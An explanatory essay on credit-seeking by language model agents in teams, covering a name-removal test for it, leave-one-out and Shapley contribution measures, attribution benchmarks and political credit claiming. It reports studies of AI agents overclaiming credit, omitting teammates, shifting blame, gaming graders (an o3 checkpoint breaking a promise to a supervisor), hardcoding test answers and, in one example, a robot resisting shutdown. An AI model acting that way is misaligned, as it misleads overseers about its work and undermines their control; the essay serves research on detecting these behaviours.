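# Credit-seeking in teams of language model agents and how to detect it

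## What credit-seeking means in a team of AI agents

Credit-seeking is behaviour that depends on the recognition it brings, such as offering to help only when the manager is in the room. An AI agent in a team seeks credit when it does something because a judge will then attribute more of the team's success to it. Developers train language models on human approval and increasingly assign several models to one task, where the person giving approval sees only part of what each model did. An agent can earn approval by improving the result, but it may also be able to earn approval by appearing more responsible for the result than it was, which could harm the team.

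### A planner, a coder and a checker

A language model agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, searching files, sending messages or keeping notes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an organisation can arrange such agents. In one, a central agent splits a job into parts, assigns them to specialist agents and combines the results. In another, the agents talk freely and none is in charge. A multi-agent workflow is any task that several language model agents divide among themselves, exchanging messages or files to deliver one result.

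For example, a shop might ask a team of three agents for a program that turns a folder of receipts into a monthly table of expenses. The planner divides the work into reading the receipts, converting foreign currencies and adding up the totals. The coder writes the program. The checker runs it on sample receipts, finds that it converts every sum at today's exchange rate instead of the rate on the day of purchase, and sends it back. The coder fixes the error, the checker passes the new version, and the coder writes a final report. A human grader reads the report, perhaps tries the program once, and gives a mark. The grader is the evaluator, the person or model whose judgment determines reward, selection or later use.

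The grader never sees most of the messages, which is not unusual. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trio, in which one agent plans, one queries a database and one interprets the results, and the whole system receives a single score between 0 and 1. In the workflows of *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a "Reasoner" works out the next step of a maths problem and an "Actor" gives the final answer, which goes to a "Verifier" if the designers have added one. Someone who reads only the last message of such a chain sees one agent's words, regardless of which agent did the hard part. So some agents are more visible than others even when none of them has done anything to become so.

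### Training on approval

Approval training reinforces whatever human raters, or models standing in for them, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences, often by showing raters two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Finally they let the first model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the common version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, the reward model gives each answer y a number r(y), fitted so that

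P(a rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability and turns equal scores into one half. Training then pushes the average score up, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The procedure takes no account of why raters preferred an answer. If they happened to like reports whose writer sounds responsible for the success, the reward model would learn to score such reports higher. Whether raters do like them is a question for evidence.

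Approval is only one of the signals used in current training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, in which a model learns the format of a good answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check such as a software test determines the score. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For the receipts team, this suggests that tests can score the program, while the wording of the report, including its account of who did what, is scored by approval.

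### Contribution, credit and claims

An agent's contribution is the difference its work makes to the team outcome. The team outcome is the quality of the joint result, measured independently of what the agents say about it. Here that could be how often the program gets the totals right. To estimate the checker's contribution, one could run the team again with a stand-in that passes everything and see how much worse the program gets. Yang and colleagues define contribution similarly, by swapping agents for a fixed baseline, and they point out that it can be negative because some agents leave the team worse off.

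An agent's contribution is not the same as its effort. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that contribution depends on the workflow, including who passes what to whom and who uses it. If the coder had used the right exchange rates the first time, the checker would have run the same tests but added nothing to the result.

Credit is the share of the team's outcome that the evaluator attributes to an agent. A credit claim is a statement or act that presents part of the outcome as an agent's own work. The coder makes a credit claim when it says "I fixed the currency conversion" or puts its name at the top of every file. Overclaiming is claiming a larger share than the agent contributed. The coder may receive far too much credit even without claiming any, because it wrote the only document that the grader read.

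Credit claiming is different from credit assignment, which is the engineer's problem of dividing a reward so that training strengthens the behaviour that earned it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked on credit assignment for decades, both across time (which steps mattered) and across agents (which members mattered). *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) poses the problem for language model teams in which one agent collects evidence, another reasons over it, and the whole team gets a single verdict. In credit claiming, the agents give the judge evidence about themselves, whereas in credit assignment the engineer only calculates how much each one contributed.

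Credit-seeking can affect how reward is divided when the calculation uses the agents' own accounts of their work. For example, if a developer has a model read the team's final report and divide the reward accordingly, the coder's boasts may increase its share considerably. They have no effect if the developer instead reruns the team without the coder and compares the results. Joint reward gives every agent in a team the same amount, so no agent can gain by claiming a larger share, but a report that impresses the grader still raises every agent's reward.

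### The test with the name removed

Credit-seeking is behaviour that would change if it no longer affected the agent's credit. In practice, this means asking whether the agent would act differently if its name were removed from the work.

Suppose the coder's report opens with "I diagnosed and fixed a serious currency fault". Run the team again, many times, and tell the coder that the grader will see no agent names and will mark only the team. If the sentence turns up as often as before, credit did not drive it. If it mostly gives way to "the checker found a currency fault, which the new version corrects", credit did. Language models vary from run to run, so the thing to compare is a pair of rates:

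dependence on credit = P(behaviour | name attached) − P(behaviour | name removed).

If the boast appears in 60 of 100 runs with the name attached and in 15 of 100 without it, the dependence is 45 percentage points.

The comparison is informative only under three conditions. The coder's name should be removed only from what the grader sees, because the agents need to know who wrote each message, and hiding that from them would change the workflow. The team's grade should still count, or the coder may behave differently just because nothing is at stake. The coder must also be told that its name has been removed, because otherwise the removal can't affect its behaviour.

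This is close to a definition of intention that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes for AI systems. Under that definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car along with it. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended the payout. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would still have reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The same test can be applied to the coder by promising it full credit whatever it writes and checking whether it still includes the boast. Like removing the name, this makes the credit the agent gets independent of what it does.

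Ward and colleagues also allow for an agent to act for several reasons at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of the three. A coder may also act for a combination of reasons, so a positive result in the name test shows that credit was one of them but does not identify any others.

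An agent can seek credit in this sense without feeling pride, enjoying praise or having conscious motives. The claim is about how its outputs vary with a condition, much as one can establish that a plant grows toward light without taking a view on whether the plant wants anything. Reid and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own vocabulary. When they write that agents "plan", they mean that the outputs would count as planning if a human produced them, without implying human-like cognition.

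*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest worked example. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what its grader prefers. The researchers took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership valued honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the agent had to promise a supervisor never to use a tool that the task required. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader was described as favouring task completion, against 9% when the grader was described as favouring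 honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

That experiment involved one model and its grader, with no teammates to share credit with. It is evidence that this kind of test can work and that sensitivity to graders can grow in training, but it is not yet evidence about credit-seeking. Two of its conventions are also useful for studying credit-seeking. First, Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, because both respond to the grader in the same way. A coder may likewise pursue credit for its own sake or because graders choose well-credited agents again, and the name test gives the same result in both cases. Second, they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks,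 not as a fixed trait. An agent might seek credit in final reports but never in its messages to the checker.

The test does not count a model as credit-seeking if it writes "I fixed it" in every report, whether or not its name is shown, even if approval training created the habit. Højmark and colleagues similarly exclude models that reliably earn high reward without representing the reward at all. A fixed habit of self-praise is still overclaiming wherever the claim exceeds the contribution, and it misleads the grader just as badly. The distinction matters in practice because hiding the agents' names would reduce credit-seeking but leave the habit unchanged.

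### When it costs the team

Credit-seeking is not bad by definition. If the coder explains its code more clearly when its name is on it, the coder is credit-seeking and the shop gets a better program. Credit-seeking is harmful when it lowers the team outcome. Detecting that requires a second comparison, between the program's quality with names attached and its quality without them. If the coder rewrites the planner's working file reader so that more of the program is its own, and the new version fails on some receipts, that would show up in both comparisons.

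A boast in the final report is harder to classify. The program is already finished, so the boast can't make its totals wrong. But it can do harm later, if the grader believes that the coder caught the currency fault and leaves the checker out of the next job. A measurement confined to one run would miss that harm.

Reid and colleagues describe the general problem as one of mixed motives, in which an agent may have reason to improve its own measured performance at the organisation's expense. In their illustration, one agent must keep a shop's shelves full and another must avoid tying up cash in unsold stock. The first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 to stay under an approval limit, and both agents meet their targets while profits collapse. Credit can be a target of this kind even when nobody has written it down as one.

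### The forms it takes

Some forms of credit-seeking occur in what an agent writes. The coder can overclaim, writing that it "designed and built" a program that the planner designed. It can present a teammate's work as its own, such as by reporting the checker's discovery in the first person. Or it can leave its teammates out, so that the grader concludes that one agent did everything. Omission is the hardest of these to catch by reading the report, because every sentence in the report is true.

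Other forms of credit-seeking involve the work itself. The coder can spend its time on features a grader will notice, such as coloured output, while leaving the exchange rates wrong. It can also replace another agent's sound plan with an equally sound one of its own to make its contribution visible, causing delay and new faults.

Shifting blame is also a form of credit-seeking, since an agent protects its share of a success by reducing its share of a failure. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) measures the two together, as the credit agents take after a success minus the blame they accept after a failure. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's role changes where it puts the blame. They wrote up failures with no clear culprit, including 100 between a planning agent and an agent that executes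 the plan, and gave each case to a model twice. The instructions differed only in the model's role, which was either the agent that had failed or an outside auditor. Across six models, 23 to 31 of the 100 cases showed the self-serving pattern, in which the model blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the auditor. The opposite pattern appeared in 3 to 10 cases.

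So the side an agent is on affects its account of a failure. But Li and colleagues did not vary whether anyone would hold the answer against the agent, so the result could reflect a habit of speech that models picked up from human writing. The same reservation applies to every form listed here. Each may be a sign of credit-seeking, but only the comparison with the name removed can establish it.

### What it is not

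Sycophancy is the behaviour most often linked to approval training. Shapira and colleagues define it narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, excluding mistakes the model would make without that signal. If the shop's owner wrongly tells the team that none of the receipts are in foreign currency, and the report agrees because of this, the report is sycophantic, but no agent's share of the credit has changed. Removing the agents' names should not stop the agreement, because a pleased grader still gives the team a better mark.

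Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. The coder might write a program that recognises the checker's sample receipts and prints stored answers for them. This too can raise the whole team's mark and leave each agent's share unchanged. The dispositions behind reward hacking and credit-seeking may still be related. Højmark and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

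An agent free-rides when it contributes less than its share, whatever it claims to have done. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans the reasoning, the other carries it out, and both share one reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank, or merely summarised or copied the first agent's work. They traced part of this to a term in the training formula that divides by the number of turns and so favours short exchanges, an explanation that doesn't involve trying to impress anyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied agents that contribute to a common pool that has to reach a target, and found that most contributed less when more of their partners were generous. Hiding agents' names should reduce credit-seeking, because conspicuous work no longer earns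 them recognition, but increase free-riding, because idling becomes safer. An agent can also do both, for example by copying the planner's answer and putting its own name on it.

A power-seeking agent aims for control, for instance over resources, other agents' decisions or whether it keeps running. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Credit could be a step toward power if graders give more authority to the agents they rate highly. But an agent is not seeking credit if it takes administrator rights it does not need and does so just as readily when nobody will know which agent did it.

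An agent can also claim someone else's idea by mistake, which can look exactly like theft. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents bug reports that included a confident but wrong suggestion from the user. The agents sometimes described the suggestion as their own idea. When one user proposed changing a function called "stack", the agent wrote of its "gut feeling" that the fault lay there. In both models audited, the rate of such first-person claims was more than double the rate in runs without a suggestion. Because the ideas were bad, the agents could expect little except blame for claiming them. Wu and colleagues call this source confusion, which seems right. An agent that loses track of whose idea was whose will sometimes take credit for good ideas too, so a grader can't conclude from such a claim alone that the agent was seeking credit.

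### Hard cases

Suppose the coder did most of the work and reports its share as 80%. If a measurement of its contribution matches that figure, the coder has claimed credit without overclaiming. The claim may still be credit-seeking if the coder gives the figure only when its name is attached. There is nothing wrong with that, and a grader who has to decide which agents to keep may find the number useful. A claim can also be false without being credit-seeking, so accuracy and dependence on credit are separate measurements.

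A summary may omit the checker because the checker's messages were no longer in the text available to the coder when it wrote the report. Reid and colleagues list this kind of loss as an ordinary weakness of language model agents, which can lose track of earlier material as an exchange gets longer. The checker still loses credit, but the omission is an error because it would persist if the coder's name were removed and would disappear if someone restored the messages. It would be credit-seeking if the coder itself chose which messages to discard, and discarded the checker's more often when it expected to be marked individually.

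Suppose the planner, as coordinator, writes the report and says "I built and tested the program". Whether this claims the other agents' work depends on the reader. A customer who deals with the team as a single product will take "I" to mean the whole system, so no agent gains credit over another. A developer who is comparing planners will take it literally. A useful test is therefore to vary the audience. If the planner writes "I" to everyone, the wording is a habit, perhaps one left over from training as a lone assistant, and the developer should correct for it. If it writes "we" to customers and "I" to the developer who ranks the agents, its wording depends on who can give it credit.

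Last, the coder is about to submit a change that would delete the original receipts, and the checker blocks it, messages the whole team in capitals, and writes a paragraph about it in the final report. Blocking the change is the most valuable thing any agent does that day, but it also looks like two forms of credit-seeking, because the checker overrides a colleague and does so conspicuously. The block and the way the checker publicizes it need separate tests. If the checker still blocks the change when its work is anonymous, and only the paragraph in the report disappears, the paragraph was credit-seeking and the block was not. The capitals may also have been useful if they kept the coder from trying the same change again an hour later.

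## How to work out what each agent contributed

An evaluator needs some measure of what an agent contributed before it can call the agent's claim inflated. Rerunning the team without the agent gives a clear estimate of its contribution if the agents work on separate pieces, but the same reruns are consistent with several estimates when agents depend on one another, as the planner, coder and checker do.

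### Leave-one-out

Suppose the shop tests the receipts program on 100 folders of receipts and counts how many monthly tables come out right. It does this for every possible group of the three agents. The coder alone scores 40, the planner and coder score 60, the coder and checker score 50, and all three score 90. Every group without the coder scores 0, because nobody writes a program.

Write v(S) for the score of a group S and N for the whole team. The leave-one-out contribution of agent i is

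LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The planner's contribution is 90 − 50 = 40, the coder's is 90 − 0 = 90, and the checker's is 90 − 60 = 30. This is the simplest form of counterfactual credit, which bases an agent's credit on how much the score changes when its work is removed or replaced. Each figure is correct as the amount the shop would lose by dropping that agent and keeping the other two. But the figures add up to 160, and the team scored only 90.

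The excess comes from counting joint gains more than once. The coder earns 40 points alone. Adding the planner to the coder brings 20 more, and adding the checker to the coder brings 10, which makes 70 in total. The team's other 20 points appear only when the planner and checker both work with the coder, perhaps because the checker can test the program against the planner's list of requirements. The team loses those 20 points if any agent is removed, so leave-one-out credits all 20 to each agent.

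### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the total in 1953. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and credit each with whatever the score gains when it joins. The Shapley value is an agent's average gain over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, n is the number of agents and |S| is the number in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Three agents can join in six orders:

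| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, checker | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Planner, checker, coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, checker | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Coder, checker, planner | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Checker, planner, coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Checker, coder, planner | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.7 | 61.7 | 11.7 |

The averages add up to 90, apart from rounding. Averaging splits each joint gain equally among the agents required to produce it. The planner gets half of the 20 points that it and the coder produce together, plus a third of the 20 points that require all three agents, for a total of 16.7.

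Yang and colleagues propose, without experiments, dividing a team's reward by the Shapley value. They choose it for three properties: agents that add the same amount to every group get equal credit, an agent that never changes the score gets none, and the credits sum to the team's score. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and is also additive across tasks, so that an agent's credit for two tasks together is the sum of its credits for each.

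### A planner that claims 40%

Suppose the planner reports that 40% of the result, or 36 of the 90 points, is its work. The planner contributed 40 points (44%) by leave-one-out, so its claim is slightly too low. It contributed 16.7 points (19%) by the Shapley value, so its claim is more than twice its share. If an evaluator rescales the leave-one-out figures to add up to 100%, the planner's share is 25%.

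The Shapley value seems the better standard for a claim about shares, since shares have to add up to a whole. Leave-one-out is the better standard for a claim about what would happen without the planner, such as "the program would have been much worse without my plan". In a team like this one, where each agent makes the others more useful, an agent's leave-one-out figure is never below its Shapley value. A planner that claims more than 44% is therefore overclaiming by both measures, and one that claims less than 19% is overclaiming by neither. Between those figures the verdict depends on the measure, so the evaluator should choose a measure before reading the claims.

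The relation reverses when agents duplicate each other. Suppose the shop adds a second checker that runs exactly the same tests. Removing either checker changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out contribution of zero, although removing both would lower the score by 30 points. If the planner and coder are always present, the Shapley value gives each checker 15. The second checker therefore takes half of the first checker's credit while adding nothing to the program, which a credit-seeking agent could exploit. Yang and colleagues write that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit under their scheme, but this is true of leave-one-out and not of the Shapley value.

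*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value and two related measures on real teams. The four benchmarks covered crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like game, office work, web-style research and competitive programming. Most teams ran on GPT-5.4 and had four or five workers, sometimes with a coordinator above them. Leave-one-out ranked the agents in much the same order as the Shapley value did, with average rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on how the researchers intervened on the agents. It used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Agreement was much worse on the office tasks (0.10 to 0.50), where two of the five agents had identical roles.

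A correct ranking of the agents' contributions may be enough to choose which agent to repair, but judging whether an agent overclaimed also requires the size of each contribution. In the receipts team, both measures rank the coder first, the planner second and the checker third, but the planner's claim of 40% is honest by one measure and not by the other.

### Removing an agent or replacing it

The coder's leave-one-out contribution of 90 reflects its position in the workflow as much as its skill, because no other agent can write code. If the shop replaced it with a cheaper coder and the team scored 75, the original coder's contribution would be 15, which is how much more the team scores with it than with the replacement. The 90 is also correct, but it measures how much the team needs someone in the role.

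Lu and colleagues found the same contrast in teams with a coordinator. On the crafting tasks, they measured how evenly the agents contributed, on a scale where 1 means that every agent mattered equally. The score was 0.58 when they measured contribution by removing agents, because the team could barely function without its coordinator. It was 0.93 when they instead replaced each agent's underlying model with GPT-OSS-120B and kept the agent's role and instructions. So a coordinator that claims most of the credit may be right that its role matters most but overstate how much its own performance contributed.

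Using a stand-in also changes the total to be divided. Yang and colleagues, whose stand-in may be an agent that does nothing or an older model, state that the credits sum to the team's score. This is true only if a team made up only of stand-ins scores zero. If that team scored 30 on the receipts, the three agents would have 60 points to share, and anyone claiming 40% of "the result" would need to specify which total they meant.

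Lu and colleagues also found agents with a negative contribution, which deserved no credit for their team's successes. On the office tasks, removing the least helpful agent by their measure raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%.

### Which outcome to measure

The checker adds 30 points to the accuracy of the receipts program but makes the job slower and more expensive. An evaluator who cares about both accuracy and speed has to decide how much weight to give each.

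Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a simulated team of doctors that discusses medical cases. They replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The agents' order of importance almost reversed between the two measures. Replacing the specialist slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain of any replacement. Replacing the three agents that hurt the ethics score most raised it by 4 points and left accuracy steady. When they removed agents instead, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. An agent in such a team could truthfully claim a large share of the credit for one outcome while damaging the other, and a single figure for its contribution would not show the damage.

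### Chance and cost

Because runs vary, every score in the example is an estimate. With 100 folders per group and independent tests, the checker's leave-one-out figure of 30 has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. A checker worth only 5 points would be hard to tell from a useless one. Using the same folders for every group and repeating each run narrow the margin, but the repeated runs cost money.

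The number of runs needed also rises with the size of the team. Leave-one-out needs one set of runs with the full team and one with each agent removed, so ten agents need 11 sets. An exact Shapley value needs a set for every possible group of agents, which is 1,023 sets for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders in which agents could join the team, which adds more random error.

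Average contributions don't settle claims about a single run. When the coder writes "I fixed a serious currency fault", it is describing one run, so testing the claim requires estimating what would have happened in that run without the checker's message. One could save the state of the run just before the message, delete the message and let the team continue. Yang and colleagues propose a similar method, which replays the record up to an absent agent's first turn and lets the others continue from there.

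A restored run may differ from the original for unrelated reasons. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this at 24 saved points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program replaced the agent, so no language model added variation. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that as well removed every discrepancy.

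The final score never changed in those tests, so the fault would not have distorted a contribution measured by outcome, but it could distort an account of who did what during the run. Restored copies agreed perfectly with one another while differing from the original, so comparing copies would not have exposed the error. Experimenters often can't control the randomness at all when a provider hosts the model. The practical remedy is to continue the run many times with the checker's message and many times without it, and compare the averages.

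### Estimates without a rerun

Because rerunning a team is expensive, several researchers have tried asking a model to predict the result instead. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving a judge model the record of a team's work, asking it how the team would have done without certain agents, and then running the reduced team to check. On the crafting tasks, the judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Their errors were mostly predictions of success where the reduced team failed, which would make the absent agents look less necessary than they were. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and standard techniques for improving a judge did not consistently help. In teams with a coordinator, the judges often got the rough order of the groups right but were badly wrong about the scores.

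In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent estimates its own marginal contribution after the task, without rerunning the team. Each agent then proposes a division of the reward, and they bargain until they agree. The paper describes the estimate as a Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every possible group, but its formula uses the same marginal contribution for every group. The average therefore equals the agent's leave-one-out contribution.

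Hua and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the simplest, one agent must give up 1 point to pull a lever so that another can escape and collect 10. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent that escapes should give its partner 5.5 points. Agents left to themselves never cooperated, while agents using the full method settled close to the equal split. The second setting was a battle game in which attacking the enemy earned an agent four times as much as healing a teammate or drawing the enemy's fire. The agreed shares in this game came within 3 percentage points of the shares the paper gives as expected. A simpler version of the method missed by up to 6.3 points, and in its largest errors the agent that most often drew fire received too small a share.

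The third setting, a simulated software company called ChatDev, is closest to the receipts team, and its results were less accurate. For a program that calculates body mass index, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward. The chief technology officer's measured contribution was 5.0% to 11.7%, while the programmer, which wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code counted, had a measured contribution of 30.9% to 47.1%. For a drawing program, four of the six roles received shares within the measured range.

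Even those ranges don't measure contribution in the sense used here. They come from a weighted count of lines of code, decisions, documents and fixes, and a decision counts in full even if any other choice would have worked as well. Hua and colleagues conclude that their method allocates credit fairly in real-world tasks, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that agents can negotiate a division that often looks reasonable. The programmer argued for a 40% share by saying "Without me, no app exists". This is the leave-one-out argument, and the coder in the receipts team could make it just as truthfully.

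### Models as outside judges

A model that receives none of the credit might divide it more accurately. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 55 scenarios in which two contestants tried to lift a box. Each scenario specified each contestant's strength, the fraction of it that the contestant used (effort), the resulting force, and whether the lift succeeded. The models then assigned credit, blame or a bonus on a scale from 0 to 10.

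The models mostly based credit on the force each contestant produced. If one contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 40% of it, and another has a strength of 5 and uses 80%, both produce a force of 4, and the models would tend to credit them about equally. People who judged the same scenarios in earlier studies gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who had tried harder. For successful lifts, the correlation between a formula based on force alone and the models' credit was between 0.58 and 0.82. The formula that best matched people's judgments of responsibility combined how hard each contestant had tried with whether more or less effort could have changed the result.

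Neither approach measures contribution. If lifting the box takes a force of 5, and one contestant supplies 6 and the other 3, the weaker contestant's leave-one-out contribution is zero, because the stronger one could have lifted the box alone. A judge that divides credit by force still gives the weaker contestant a third of it, and a judge that divides credit by effort may give more. In the receipts team, a judge that credits output would probably favour the coder, who writes the whole program, over the checker, whose one short message keeps it from failing.

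*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with ten models from three companies, found that force still best explained most models' judgments. Larger models came closer to human judgments, differing mainly in how they assigned blame for failures. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may judge differently. The tested models also had an easier task than a real evaluator, who has to work out from messages and files how much each agent did.

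Researchers have tested that harder task mainly on failures. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, a judge has to name the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. The failures come from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems, according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026). *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at this kind of diagnosis, and that a small model trained for it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

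Later benchmarks establish by experiment what caused a failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure, so each label rests on a counterfactual. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 of these runs, all from a single agent playing a text game. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs.

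The benchmark's inserted errors had recognisable wording, so a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the error every time. Xu and Gao also trained judges on the benchmark's answers. These judges scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. The judges had learned to locate the error by where the agent's reasoning stopped. A high score on this kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can trace causes.

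Identifying every faulty agent in a team is harder still. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the full set of faulty agents in a conversation, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 gave exactly the right set 20.7% of the time. With partial credit, it scored 50.0%, while labeling every agent faulty scored 49.2%. The task may be hard partly because a failure can have several plausible causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses expert annotations of 289 failures from more than one perspective instead of requiring a single answer.

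Attribution also depends on what the judge can see. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark that includes the inputs each agent received as well as its outputs, and TelemetrySuffBench reports that the fuller records improved attribution by up to 76.5%. A grader who reads only the coder's final report has far less information than the judges in any of these tests. Letting a judge run code may help further. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), a model that could execute code and tests agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another, though the benefit of running code varied between models. The model only had to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault, a much coarser question than how to divide credit for a result among three agents.

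## Credit claiming in politics

Voters judge politicians much as the grader judges the receipts team, hearing about results but seeing almost none of the work. Since at least the 1970s, political scientists have studied how politicians use this, and some of their evidence comes from real elections.

### Benefits that one person can claim

Mayhew's *Congress* (1974) sorts what members of the United States Congress do to get re-elected into three activities. Advertising means making one's name known and well regarded through messages with little or no political content, such as a booklet on infant care sent to new parents. Position taking means publicly stating a judgment, such as that a war should end. Credit claiming means acting so that people who matter politically believe one is personally responsible for getting the government to do something they want. People who believe this will want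 to keep the member in office so that they get more of what they want.

The coder in the receipts team could do all three: introduce itself warmly in every message, declare that accuracy matters more than speed, and write "I fixed the currency conversion". Any of these might please a grader, but only the last is a claim that the coder caused something.

Because Congress has 535 members, each has to find a piece of the government's work that voters will believe was one person's doing. Mayhew calls the usual pieces "particularized benefits", which have two properties. The benefit goes to a person, group or place small enough for a single member to be recognised as the one who claimed it. It also appears to be handed out case by case, with the member having a say. A dam qualifies, as does a missing pension cheque that the member's office tracks down. Social security payments do not, because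 everyone who is eligible gets them.

Large achievements are harder to claim credit for. Hardly anyone would believe a member of Congress who said "I am responsible for the highway program", since many members must have supported it and voters cannot easily check who did what. When the benefit is local, voters' difficulty in checking helps the member, who may get credit for a dam that someone else secured. Mayhew quotes a member of the committee that handled such projects as saying that "if your name is associated with it, you get all the credit".

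So seeking credit affects which work people do as well as what they say about it. By the same logic, a credit-seeking coding agent would tend to add a self-contained export button rather than help the planner tighten the requirements, even if the requirements mattered more to the result.

Mayhew recognizes that some audiences are better informed. In the 1960s the postal workers' unions followed the congressional committees on the post office closely, and they gave money and volunteers to members who supported them on pay. Members could win credit from the unions for committee work that ordinary voters never heard about. Mayhew acknowledged that he had little evidence on how much any of this affected election results.

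### What voters reward

Researchers had often assumed that legislators get more credit when more money is spent in their districts. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) objected in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* that voters have neither the information nor the motivation to track this spending. The three researchers ran a series of experiments to test how voters do assign credit, which *The Impression of Influence* (Grimmer, Westwood and Messing, 2013) describes in full.

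In one experiment, 462 people installed a Facebook application that showed some of them a daily message from their own representative for five days. The researchers wrote the messages. One group read about grants for the district, another read advertising such as news of a student art prize, and a control group got no messages. Afterwards, 90% of the grants group and 87% of the advertising group could pick out their representative's name, compared with 58% of the control group. But the grants group rated the representative about half a point higher than the advertising group did, on a seven-point scale, at bringing money to the district, so credit claims did more than make the name familiar.

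Another experiment varied what the politician had achieved. The researchers showed about 2,000 people an article in which one of their own senators had secured money for local roads, had requested it, or planned to request it. On average, the articles raised the senator's rating by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. Securing the money raised the rating only 0.2 points more than requesting it or planning to. Readers had noticed the difference, since those told that the money was secured were 11 percentage points more likely to expect it to arrive.

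The amount of money also mattered little. When an unnamed representative won a grant for local police, warmth rose from 43 points for a $10,000 grant to 54 for a $1.4 million grant, then stayed almost flat up to $10 million. In a second version, about roads, warmth showed no clear response to the amount.

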